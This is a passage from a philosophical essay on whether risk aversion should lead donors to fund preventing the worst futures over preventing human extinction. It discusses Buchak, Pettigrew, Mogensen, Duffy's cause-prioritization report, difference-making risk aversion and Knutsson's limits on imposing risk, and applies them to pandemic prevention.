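The amount of benefit given up for safety still matters on this view, unlike under maximin, the rule of looking only at the worst case. A risk-neutral future person in Buchak's example would give up at most about 421 units of benefit in the world without disaster for the safer policy. At an exponent of 2.5 she would give up at most about 1,086, and if the safer policy meant giving up more, she too would choose the industrious policy.

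### How cautious is too cautious

Buchak suggests, in what she calls a very speculative estimate, that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit. The better half then gets one sixth of the weight, so r(0.5) = 1/6. For a risk function of the form x^k, that means 0.5^k = 1/6, so k = log 6 / log 2, or about 2.6. She adds that this is far more cautious than most people are.

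The verdict on the three charities changes at an exponent of about 1.41, well within Buchak's limit. At that exponent, the worse half of outcomes counts only about 1.7 times as much as the better half. At 2.6, the extra chance of misery that the Happy Future Fund creates outweighs its benefits about ten to one. In Pettigrew's model, Buchak's default would therefore count strongly against paying for survival. The verdict does not change, however, if the miserable future is much less likely than Pettigrew assumes.

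### Pettigrew's version for groups

Buchak's principle covers one person at a time, and Pettigrew wants one that covers large groups. He imagines a host planning an indoor party during the COVID-19 pandemic who can afford either better air filters or better food. The guests all agree on how good each outcome would be and how likely it is that somebody is infectious. The host is risk-neutral and judges the food the better choice, but most of the guests are cautious enough to prefer the filters. Pettigrew thinks she should buy the filters. He concludes that a choice that might harm people should reflect their attitudes to risk, with extra weight for the more cautious.

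The example does not support the extra weight, because the cautious guests are already a majority. The case in the preprint supports it better. In it, eight roped hikers reach a dangerous stretch of mountain, and the leader has to decide at once whether to go on. She knows that five of them would accept the risk and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

He also finds Buchak's default too strict. On his reading, it rules out a risk if there is even a one in a million chance that someone would refuse it, whatever the other evidence about that person. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens consider them too dangerous. He also sees nothing wrong with taking a cautious friend on holiday to Bucharest, which might be merely good or might be wonderful, instead of Budapest, which is certain to be very good, because nobody can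 come to harm. So he restricts the principle to choices that might do harm. For these choices, he proposes a collective risk function, such as an average of individual risk functions that gives more weight to cautious people, and applies it to the total welfare in each outcome.

When the choice affects who will live, he adds a condition that he regards as certain. If we would refuse a risk on behalf of each population that might exist, we should also refuse it when we don't know which one will exist. Studies suggest that most people today are fairly risk-averse, and he expects this to continue.

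### A lottery for two people

Mogensen argues that Pettigrew's rule does not respect people's attitudes to risk. He divides the Allais lottery between two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who value money in the same way and are equally cautious.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
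| Gamble F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F. It gives her $1 million for certain, and it gives him a ten-ticket chance of $5 million instead of an eleven-ticket chance of $1 million. If $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million and r(x) = x², their separate risk-weighted values add up to 1.02 under F and about 1.002 under E. But whichever ticket comes up, the two gambles produce the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. The total is therefore the same on every ticket, and a rule that applies a risk function to the total is indifferent between E and F.

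Mogensen objects that this rule permits E. We are supposed to defer to people's attitudes to risk so that we can justify our choice to each of them, but we could give neither Afryea nor Beom-seok a good reason for E. A rule that followed this rationale would evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own risk function before combining them.

In the preprint, Pettigrew had already answered a related objection, that no choice can be right if everyone it affects prefers another. Suppose option A gives Ann an even chance of 12 or −8 and gives Bob nothing, while option B gives that gamble to Bob and 1 to Ann. Ann is risk-neutral and prefers A, because the gamble is worth 2 to her. Bob is slightly risk-averse, with an exponent of 1.4, and also prefers A, because the gamble is worth about −0.4 to him. But the total is one unit higher under B whichever way the gamble turns out, so anyone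 who wants the greatest total must choose B against both their preferences, with or without a risk function. The conflict arises because Ann and Bob have different attitudes to risk.

Mogensen accepts this point. He argues only that someone who asks us to be cautious out of respect for the people we affect can't then overrule what those people all want, not that overruling a unanimous preference is always wrong.

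Pettigrew replied to a draft of the paper in 2023. According to Mogensen, he argued that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to other people, because evidence and moral theory already settle the probabilities and values. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. A host who picked E could say that it did as well as any option by the pair's shared risk function, but the same is true of F, and would be true under any risk function, so this defence would hold whatever the pair's attitudes to risk. He also thinks that the reply needs some moral reason besides producing good outcomes. That is awkward for Pettigrew, who aims his argument at longtermists who think only good outcomes matter.

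Mogensen's appeal to disrespect is his weaker argument, since people disagree about whether choosing E would wrong anyone. His point about consequentialism is harder to answer. If several risk functions are equally rational and only outcomes matter, it isn't wrong for a donor to use her own.

### People who might never exist

Working out each person's prospects separately has its own difficulty when the choice affects who will be born. A person who exists only in some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so her risk-weighted prospects are undefined. The four futures in Pettigrew's model contain almost entirely different people. In Buchak's table, "future people" looks like a fixed group, but a disaster or economic change would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the outcomes would have fewer people in common with each generation.

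Mogensen considers several ways around this. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for attitudes to risk has little bearing on the distant future. We could give nonexistence a welfare of zero, which he finds as hard to believe as giving logic a temperature. Or we could work out each person's prospects assuming that a given population exists, and then apply the risk function again across the possible populations.

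This last method goes wrong in a simple case. Take three equally likely states, with r(x) = x². Afryea has welfare 4, 10 and 0 in them. Beom-seok doesn't exist in the first state and has welfare 0 and 10 in the others. Csaba has welfare 0 in the first two states and doesn't exist in the third. The gamble scores 6.67. Now suppose that Csaba also exists in the third state, with welfare 1. The last two states then contain the same people, so the method groups them and applies the risk function within that group as well as across the populations. The score falls to 4.56, although the only change is the addition of a life worth living.

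Mogensen says he knows of no principle that avoids all these problems. So when a policy determines who will exist, Buchak's justification for her cautious default doesn't hold. Her argument still works for people who will exist whichever policy we choose, including children alive now.

### Harm, consent and the tilt toward caution

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should guide us at all. On Buchak's own theory, an attitude to risk is a judgement about how to pursue one's goals. If it is only such a judgement, they see little reason to adopt someone's attitude when trying to serve his interests, unless we are his legal proxy or elected representative. If it is part of his interests, we face the same conflict as in the two-person lottery, where a policy that is better for everyone affected is no better from an impartial point of view. They add that if the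 unanimously preferred policy made a third party worse off, we would have trouble justifying it to him.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also object to giving caution extra weight. Buchak concedes that she cannot explain why someone who ends up badly may complain that we were too bold, while someone who ends up well may not complain that we were too timid. She relies on cases like the seatbelt example. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point to even-handed alternatives, such as using the average of all reasonable attitudes. If reasonable attitudes extend as far on the bold side as on the cautious side, that average is risk-neutral, and the argument for caution fails.

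Another alternative is to rank one option above another only if every reasonable attitude to risk does. This rule does not rank the Happy Future Fund against the Quiet End Foundation, because risk-neutral and cautious people disagree about them. But it does rank the Misery Prevention Fund above doing nothing, because the fund only moves probability from the worst outcome to a better one, which is an improvement on every reasonable attitude.

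Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think most people's reaction to the hikers case comes from a simpler principle, that the leader should not expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This principle also fits cases that are difficult for Pettigrew's rule. A doctor may perform a risky operation with good expected results on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious he is in general. Buchak can agree, because she allows that consent might replace knowledge of someone's attitude to risk. We may also give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew's principle permits this only because he limits it to harm, which suggests that harm is what matters in the hikers case too.

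Their remaining objection is that our choices can change the risk attitudes we are supposed to consult. In "Earlier or Later?", a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can have a different child in her thirties, who will certainly have a satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, she should have had the other, because the cautious child's attitude counts against the gamble of having a child early and the risk-loving child's attitude favours it.

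The obvious repair is to judge each option by the attitudes that would exist if she took it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply with "City or Suburb?", in which a child has an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever the family lives. The suburb is slightly more pleasant, but children grow up cautious there and bold in the city. Under the repaired rule, the family should choose the city because a bold person values the gamble more, even though the child's life would be slightly worse there whether it went well or badly.

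These puzzles are a smaller problem for Buchak's view than for Pettigrew's. Nobody knows how cautious the people of 2200 will be under either climate policy, so her default gives them the same attitude in both cases and no reversal occurs. Pettigrew uses evidence about people's actual attitudes, which could vary from one future to another. His condition requires every possible population to be risk-averse, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt. In his model, the ranking of the charities would stay the same as long as every population's collective exponent was above 1.41, even if the exponents differed. But the evidence about attitudes comes from people alive now, and the futures last up to a billion years.

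### The donor's own caution

These objections do not rule out a donor being cautious on her own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh list this among the positions their arguments leave open, and Pettigrew's weaker argument, in which each donor uses her own risk function, does not rely on anyone else's. One might object that a cautious donor imposes her attitude to risk on people who may not share it, and Mogensen compares choosing for others in this way to paternalism. But a donor who maximises expected utility imposes an attitude too, and if Buchak is right that nothing singles out plain probabilities as the correct weights, neither donor is more at fault.

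This permission is nearly all the argument requires for a private donor choosing between preventing extinction and preventing the worst futures. If she is even slightly cautious herself, the Misery Prevention Fund becomes much easier to justify. She does not need to believe that future people are cautious, or that she owes them caution. But she can't demand the same caution of others, for example by telling a risk-neutral foundation that it wrongs future generations by spending its money on pandemic vaccines.

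Risk aversion is harder for governments to justify, since an official's personal preference for safety is a poor reason for a public policy. But climate policy has other support. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent as the source of popular intuitions, though they do not endorse it. If there is such a duty, it counts against a policy that raises the chance of disaster from 1 to 5 per cent. It gives little reason to move money from preventing extinction to preventing the worst futures, because a gift to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the miserable future by about one in a trillion, which few people would call a serious risk.

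## A donor who wants to be confident of making a difference

A private donor may act on her own caution, but donors are cautious about different things. The donors in Pettigrew's model fear that the world will turn out badly, and the argument for preventing the worst futures relies on that fear. Many real donors fear that their money will achieve nothing, or distrust a project if nobody can estimate its chance of success. A donor who mainly fears waste may reach a different conclusion when choosing between global health, preventing extinction and preventing the worst futures.

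### The Rethink Priorities comparison

Laura Duffy's report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), compares ways of spending $1,000 on three causes. In global health, the money could buy bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation or fund lobbying for road safety laws, which has about a 24 per cent chance of succeeding. For animals, it could fund campaigns to get hens out of cages, machines that stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, or a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds.

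The third cause is reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future. Duffy models a "risky" project that has a larger expected effect but is less likely to have any effect and may increase the danger. She compares it with a "conservative" project that has a smaller but surer effect. She assumes that the effects last 100 to 1,000 years in one version and 10,000 to 100,000 years in another.

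She measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For animals, she adjusts the figure for the probability that the species is sentient (about 90 per cent for hens and 40 per cent for shrimp) and for how much it can feel compared with a human.

The report contains several formal models of caution:

- **Caution about the world.** Duffy applies REU to eight possible states of the world, which depend on whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.
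- **Caution about the difference made.** She applies the same rule to the change that the donation makes, counting doing nothing as zero. She developed this model with her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck. A variant, weighted linear utility, gives bad results extra weight according to their size instead of their rank. In both, existential-risk work succeeds only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.
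- **Caution about uncertain estimates.** The donor gets credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, but gives extra weight to the lowest estimates of how much her gift lowers it. Duffy also adds this kind of caution to the first model.

The table shows the corrected results at moderate levels of risk aversion and the higher level of caution about estimates. Each score is a power of ten, so 3.1 means about 1,300 units of benefit for $1,000, and −3.8 means about 6,300 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

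| Project | Risk-neutral | Cautious about the world | Cautious about the world and estimates | Cautious about the difference made | Credit for lowering risk, cautious about estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, long effect | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | −5.1 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, long effect | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −3.8 | 4.4 |
| Risky existential-risk project, short effect | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.2 | −3.3 | −3.1 |
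| Conservative existential-risk project, short effect | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 2.5 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Bed nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For a risk-neutral donor, the risky project with a long effect is about 80 times as good as cage-free campaigns. A donor who is cautious about the difference she makes would think all four existential-risk projects worse than doing nothing, because she gives extra weight to the small chance of causing a catastrophe and very little to the small chance of preventing one. The table assumes she would choose a gamble to save 1,000 people over saving ten for certain only if the gamble had at least a 5 per cent chance of success. If her risk function is x^k, that means an exponent of about 1.54. Duffy finds that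 a requirement of 3 per cent, or an exponent of about 1.31, is enough to rule out every existential-risk project.

Caution about the world also makes existential-risk work less attractive in this model, but the effect is much smaller. The risky, long-lasting project goes from about 80 times better than cage-free campaigns to about 16 times better. The risky project with a short effect goes from level with the campaigns to about six times worse. Duffy explains that there is probably already so much hen suffering that a donor who wants to avoid bad states of the world has an extra reason to reduce it.

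Duffy corrected the report in November 2023. She had overestimated the share of shrimp that die just before slaughter, and fixing this raised the estimate for stunning from about 30 to 38 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 19 for bed nets. She also replaced a figure for the burden of malaria that included other tropical diseases, which made no noticeable difference. The first summary table gave only whole powers of ten, which made stunning and bed nets look equally good to a risk-neutral donor. The new table has decimals. Duffy does not explain in her list of changes why the long-lasting conservative project now scores much worse under weighted linear utility (−3.8 instead of −2). None of this affects the main conclusions.

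### What the ranking leaves out

None of the model's eight states is a long future worse than extinction, and none of the listed projects tries to prevent a miserable future. Duffy mentions future suffering risks as a possible extension.

The column for caution about the world therefore cannot test the argument for preventing the worst futures. In a model that included miserable futures, preventing extinction would make those futures more likely and so score lower in that column. A project to prevent miserable futures would need its own row, because the other rows don't give its score. The report does show how quickly a project that seldom succeeds loses value for a donor who wants to make a difference herself, and that applies to work on preventing the worst futures too.

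*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series that includes Duffy's report, makes a similar criticism, that the series looks at extinction when existential risk is broader. The reviewer thinks this could matter a great deal, because preventing extinction often has only a temporary effect, since people who survive one danger can die out in the next. Some other changes might be permanent, such as the values a powerful AI system starts with. How long an effect lasts changes Duffy's risk-neutral results by a factor of about 60, so work that steers humanity away from a lasting bad state might score very highly. The reviewer calls these ideas speculative and adds that extinction could also end a lasting good state.

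### One gift, judged in different ways

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, separate aversion to risk in the value of the world from aversion to risk in the difference one makes. We can see how they diverge by returning to the example with a good future worth 100 (50 per cent likely), extinction worth 0 (40 per cent) and a terrible future worth −100 (10 per cent). Suppose a donor can afford one of three grants:

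- A health grant adds 0.5 units of good for certain, whatever future follows.
- An extinction grant moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future.
- A worst-future grant moves half a percentage point from the terrible future to the good one.

| Value of the grant | Health | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious about the world, r(x) = x² | 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
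| Cautious about the difference made, r(x) = x² | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

As before, the donor who is cautious about the world prefers the worst-future grant. The donor who is cautious about her own difference compares a 1 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good by preventing extinction with a 0.5 per cent chance of doing 200 by preventing a terrible future. The expected values are equal, but squaring the probabilities makes the worst-future grant worth only half as much to her. Its disadvantage can be much larger in practice, because a gift can prevent a terrible future only if one would otherwise have happened. In Pettigrew's four-future model, that limits the chance of success to one in ten million, compared with one in a hundred for preventing extinction.

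This order assumes that everyone the extinction grant saves goes on to the good future. In the earlier version of the example, that grant also added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of the terrible future. A donor who minds doing harm as well as achieving nothing would score it at about −0.39, worse than both the worst-future grant and giving nothing. She could refuse to take responsibility for terrible futures, but then it is hard to see why she should take credit for good ones. So wanting to be confident of making a difference favours preventing extinction over preventing the worst futures only if the donor ignores this possible harm or thinks it extremely unlikely.

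Many donors with this attitude split their money between charities. If two health charities each have an independent 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing, splitting a gift between them cuts the chance of total failure to 25 per cent. Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that risk-avoidance and ambiguity aversion can each be a good reason to split. But splitting does not help with long shots like these. Half an extinction grant and half a worst-future grant together score about 0.006, less than the extinction grant alone.

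### Unknown probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Many people show it when choosing between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. They would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Clatterbuck describes this attitude as an objection to betting without knowing the chances, not a fear of bad outcomes.

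One way to formalise it, which Greaves and colleagues use, takes the highest and lowest expected values that the evidence allows and combines them:

value = (1 − α) × highest + α × lowest

A donor with α above 0.5 is ambiguity-averse. Suppose the probability of the terrible future could be anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent, extinction stays at 40 per cent, and the good future takes the rest. A project that removes a twentieth of the risk of the terrible future gains 0.2 units if that risk is 2 per cent and 1.8 units if it is 18 per cent. A health project, by comparison, certainly gains 1 unit.

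If the donor has an α of 0.8 and dislikes ambiguity in what she achieves, she values the project against the terrible future at 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.52 and chooses health. If she instead dislikes ambiguity in how the world will go, she gives most weight to the case where the terrible future is likely, which is also where the project helps most. She then values the project at 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.48 and chooses it over health. So the same dislike of unknown probabilities can lower or raise the value of worst-future work by about half.

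The mixed results in the Rethink Priorities table come from ambiguity about what the donor achieves. The risky existential-risk projects count as harmful because they may backfire, while the conservative ones still do well. If a project reliably lowered the risk of a terrible future, a donor with this attitude might support it even if it would almost certainly prove unnecessary.

### Is it benevolent to care about one's own difference?

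Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. In their main example, a coin toss determines how good the world will be. (They use a small positive number x for the bonus in the last cell, which is 5 here.)

| Value of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
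| Option B | 10 | 25 |

Option A gives an even chance of 20 or 10. Option B gives an even chance of 25 or 10, which is better for the world. But A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 25. With r(x) = x², the difference-making donor scores B at 6.25 and A at 10, so she chooses A. B stochastically dominates A, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. They argue that nobody who cares only about how good the world is would choose a dominated option.

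Their other objection is that people who each want to be confident of making a difference can do less good together. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to half a life, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. If r(x) = x², each of them scores the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe project. Together they do the equivalent of saving three lives, but the two risky projects would certainly have saved four. Greaves and colleagues show that aversion to ambiguity about one's own difference can lead to the same kind of loss.

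They suggest that many people with this attitude really want their own lives to have meaning. They doubt this makes sense for someone whose idea of a meaningful life is being benevolent, though they don't claim it is always wrong.

One reply is to use difference-making caution only when it does not lead to a dominated choice. The donor in our example could then choose the health grant, because the worst-future grant does not dominate it. The health grant makes every outcome slightly better, while the worst-future grant makes the worst outcome less likely. But this shows only that her choice is permissible, not that it is a good way of pursuing a better world. Like worst-future work, Option B helps when the world would otherwise be at its worst. A donor who looks only at the difference she makes ignores this.

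A defender may also say that wanting charity to achieve something need not be selfish. People can object when someone else spends millions on a project that almost certainly does nothing, even though their own lives gain no meaning either way. They may want a whole community of donors to make a difference, and that wish gives them less reason to avoid long shots. If ten donors counted their worst-future grants together, they would have a 5 per cent chance of doing 200 units of good, and their joint score would be 0.5, ten times as much per grant as before. Greaves and colleagues accept that a group with this attitude would avoid Rio and Renzo's mistake. But they ask why the group should not include everyone, since its members would then come close to caring simply about how good the world is.

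In *Better difference-making views* (2024), St Jules instead suggests ways to revise these views so that the comparison depends less on which outcome goes with which state of the world, and inaction is no longer treated as the default. He warns that most of the revised versions make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available, and that they could favour long shots even more than risk neutrality does. A donor who adopted difference-making caution to avoid long shots might therefore not want these revisions.

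### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers would exclude long shots more directly, by treating very small probabilities as zero. Greaves and colleagues cite Bradley Monton, who argues that it is not rational for an altruist to maximise expected value when her sacrifice will almost certainly achieve nothing. This rule's effect depends on which probability the donor ignores.

If the donor ignores unlikely outcomes, the worst futures may drop out of her calculation. Suppose she ignores anything less likely than one in a million. In Pettigrew's model, she then ignores the miserable future, at one in ten million, but still counts extinction and the long happy future. The Misery Prevention Fund becomes worthless. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund goes from doing about 9 million utiles of harm to doing about 6 million of good. Extinction is now the worst remaining outcome,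 so caution about the world becomes a reason to prevent it.

That result depends heavily on the threshold and on how the donor groups outcomes. If she counts slavery under an oligarchy, a war between machines and a permanent police state as separate futures, each might fall below the threshold and be ignored, even though their combined probability is above it. It seems arbitrary that dividing the futures more finely makes them matter less.

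She might instead ignore small chances that her own gift will make a difference. Greaves and colleagues point out that for most donors to extinction-risk work, the small probability is that of their gift making a difference, because the probability of extinction itself may not be small. They note that the rule leads to much the same problems as difference-making risk aversion, and cite a thesis by Petra Kosonen. Suppose a million donors each have a separate one in ten million chance of preventing extinction. If they all ignore it, they give up a combined chance of about one in ten.

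*Rethink's CURVE Sequence* objects that risk aversion does not avoid fanaticism, the practice of letting tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do. This is right about caution over how the world turns out, because a tiny chance of disaster influences a cautious donor more than a risk-neutral one, so this kind of caution is unlikely to help someone avoid long shots.

### Donors with mixed motives

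Most donors care both about how the world goes and about the difference they make themselves. Suppose a donor scores each of the three grants by taking a weighted average of its value under the two attitudes, with r(x) = x² for both. The worst-future grant beats the extinction grant unless she puts almost 99 per cent of the weight on making a difference herself, but the health grant beats both once that weight reaches about 65 per cent.

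These figures come from invented probabilities, but they suggest that a donor's wish to be confident of making a difference seldom settles the choice between preventing extinction and preventing the worst futures. It mainly moves money out of both and into causes like global health, where a single gift is likely to help somebody. A donor can tell how much of her caution comes from this wish by asking whether she would be just as glad if the terrible future were avoided without her gift playing any part.

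## Preventing a pandemic that could end humanity

Pandemic prevention appeals to donors with different motives. Those who want to be confident of helping can support it because vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection keep ordinary outbreaks small, while those who care about the far future can support it because there is a small chance that a disease will kill everyone. Pandemic prevention is also the clearest example of work that makes human survival more likely without trying to make the future better.

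### What prevention changes

Work to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity also saves people who would have died in ordinary outbreaks. It lowers the chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves survivors, and it lowers the chance of extinction. Lowering the chance of extinction makes every long future more likely, good or bad.

The argument for moving money elsewhere focuses on that last effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that cutting extinction risk makes it more likely that humanity will have a future, perhaps one in which it settles space and creates far more minds than have ever lived, but often does not reliably improve that future. If that future goes badly, or just not well enough, the harm is on a vastly larger scale. The Center also warns that because people want themselves and their families to survive, work on survival motivates them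 more easily than work on distant suffering, which they may neglect even if they care about it.

Protecting people alive now is still a reason to prevent such a pandemic. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only the 7.6 billion people alive when it appeared, not the happy people who might live later. Extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, so even a fairly small cut in its probability could be very cost-effective.

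Pettigrew's model of the four futures gives these people almost no weight, because it assigns only 10^4 utiles to a century of mediocre life for everyone. To include them, suppose a pandemic programme lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in 100,000, as the Happy Future Fund does. On average it saves 76,000 of the 7.6 billion people. Suppose also that each person saved lives another forty years, and count every year, generously, as a full utile. For a donor with an exponent of 1.5, those lives are worth about 4.5 million utiles, half of the roughly 9 million she otherwise loses, on balance, because the programme makes the miserable future more likely. At an exponent of 2, they make up only a third of the loss.

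Prevention may also only delay extinction, since people who escape one pandemic can die out in a later disaster. If this happens half the time, prevention raises the chance of each long future by only half as much. The loss at an exponent of 1.5 then falls to about 4.5 million, and the two sides balance. A risk-averse agent can therefore accept saving people now as a reason to continue, and those people make up more of the total when the work affects the distant future less. Whether that reason is enough depends on how cautious she is and how likely she thinks a miserable future is.

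### Would the survivors build a good future?

Preventing extinction does no harm on balance if survival leads to a good future often enough. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue that, on most moral views that add up everyone's welfare, a future in which humanity's descendants settle space is probably good on average.

They do not reach this conclusion by extending present trends. Their rough model assumes that humans spread through space living as they do now, along with farmed and wild animals. Total welfare in the model is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

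Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is that future people might want what we would want after long reflection, or things we would neither like nor dislike, but are much less likely to want the exact opposite of what we would want. They therefore expect future people to devote far more resources to making lives good than to making lives bad. They accept that indifference can do terrible harm as a side effect, as in factory farming, where people want cheap meat and not animal suffering. But they think even a little concern for the minds that future people create could prevent most of this harm with little sacrifice.

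Critics think this is too optimistic. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering that humans cause would have been badly wrong, because industrial animal farming was about to expand enormously. Artificial minds may be even harder to sympathise with than animals. The values that dominate the far future may also be the ones that spread best, and a society eager to grow could outnumber one that considers how its members feel.

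Another objection applies to people who value more than pleasure. If a very good future needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and much else together, most futures will lack something important. Intense pain is bad even without any of these, so it is easier to create a great deal of harm than a great deal of good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz would answer that people try to create good things and seldom try to create suffering. Both sides are extrapolating from a single example of a technological civilisation.

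A risk-averse agent can accept most of what Brauner and Grosse-Holz say and still disagree with them about what to fund. Their conclusion does not depend on most futures being good, because they argue that the good ones contain more value than the bad ones contain harm. Risk aversion weakens this kind of argument, though how much depends on the probabilities. The survival grant in the three-outcome example was still worth making with r(x) = x², while in Pettigrew's model the reason to fund survival disappears at an exponent of about 1.41.

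Some people hope that survivors will learn whether settling space would be a disaster, and refrain if so. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option to refrain adds little value, because people who would refrain for moral reasons would probably have built a fairly decent civilisation anyway, while cruel or indifferent rulers would go ahead. In a rough model where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, they estimate the option's benefit at 0.07. Even that may be too high for a donor who follows REU, since she can prefer acting at once to keeping options open.

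### What would take humanity's place

A pandemic that killed every human would probably leave most other species alive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that another animal could develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years left on Earth, or that beings from elsewhere could settle the space that humans would have occupied. Preventing extinction then replaces one uncertain future with another. In a simplified form of their calculation:

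value of preventing extinction = H − p × N

H is the value of a future with humanity, N is the value of a future with a replacement, and p is the probability that a replacement appears. N is probably lower than H, because our considered values probably depend in part on human culture and the human brain. So a person who thinks humanity's future will be bad should be less opposed to preventing extinction than if the alternative were an empty universe.

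That doesn't make prevention good in her view. If H is negative, the formula gives a positive result only if N is more than 1/p times as bad as H. With a one in ten chance of a replacement, the replacement would have to be more than ten times as bad as humanity. Critics see little evidence for this. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and to some animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. A species that needed millions of years to evolve would start later and reach less of the universe, so it could do less damage.

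Humanity might also relieve suffering that already exists beyond Earth. In an estimate they call a wild guess, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about and that, if so, a quarter of altruistic spending would go to reducing harm. They also assume that future people would spend 40 times as much on aims we would share as on aims we would abhor. On these figures, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it deliberately creates. But it would create more than it relieves if the ratio were below about 21, and a pessimist could easily think that even 10 is too high.

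In Pettigrew's model, extinction is a modest but safe outcome, while survival carries about a one in ten million chance of misery. But another civilisation might replace us after extinction. If the chance of that were one in ten, and that civilisation had about a one in a million chance of misery on the same scale, extinction would be as likely to lead to misery as survival. Nobody can estimate such a number, but the possibility leaves a cautious person with no safe option. Giving more weight to bad outcomes does not help her judge which of two poorly understood futures is more dangerous.

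### Knutsson's limit on imposing risk

An agent could also oppose survival work because of how it distributes risk, even if she expected a good future. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, draws on philosophers who hold that exposing someone to a risk always needs a justification, and a stronger one if the possible harm is great, the person has not consented, or somebody else would benefit. Knutsson finds it especially wrong to risk great harm to others for a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. A driver may endanger pedestrians by driving a little less carefully than usual to get an injured stranger to hospital and save him from chronic pain, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

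Knutsson applies this to the distant future. The victims of a miserable future would almost certainly be different people from those who would have lived in a happy one. They cannot consent, and they would bear the risk for the sake of others. If people alive now want humanity to continue partly because it gives meaning to their own projects, they are also deciding for their own benefit. Knutsson doubts that the absence of happy future people is bad at all, but his argument does not depend on that doubt.

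He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to ones that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. His examples include avoiding great wars, improving people's moral character, and helping victims of aggression defend themselves.

Taken literally, the limit forbids most effective work against an extinction-level pandemic, because anything that helps humanity survive without otherwise changing the future makes a miserable future slightly more likely.

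A literal reading would also count against ordinary life-saving. Knutsson himself observes that a person who survives may go on to cause harm, for example by buying animal products, and may have children who will suffer. Both are true of a young woman saved from appendicitis. Knutsson sees less risk in help that leaves the number of beings about the same, such as treating an older person's joint pain or preventing crimes that ruin lives without ending them.

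However, Knutsson does not say we should let people die. He counts serious illness as a "personal disaster", a disaster for one individual, and he thinks we should treat the deaths in an extinction like those in any other mass disaster. On this view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them, and extinction in itself adds nothing. Protecting people from a plague is therefore like the drive to the hospital, where the driver accepts a very small added risk to strangers to prevent a grave harm. The word "generally" in his conclusion also leaves room for exceptions.

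On this more permissive reading, Knutsson's reasons count much more against building a sealed shelter for a few thousand people than against improving vaccines or ventilation. These improvements could save millions of people in disasters far short of extinction. The shelter would save few lives by comparison, and most of its value would lie in the generations who might descend from the people inside. A donor who cares about both present lives and the worst futures might find this distinction sensible.

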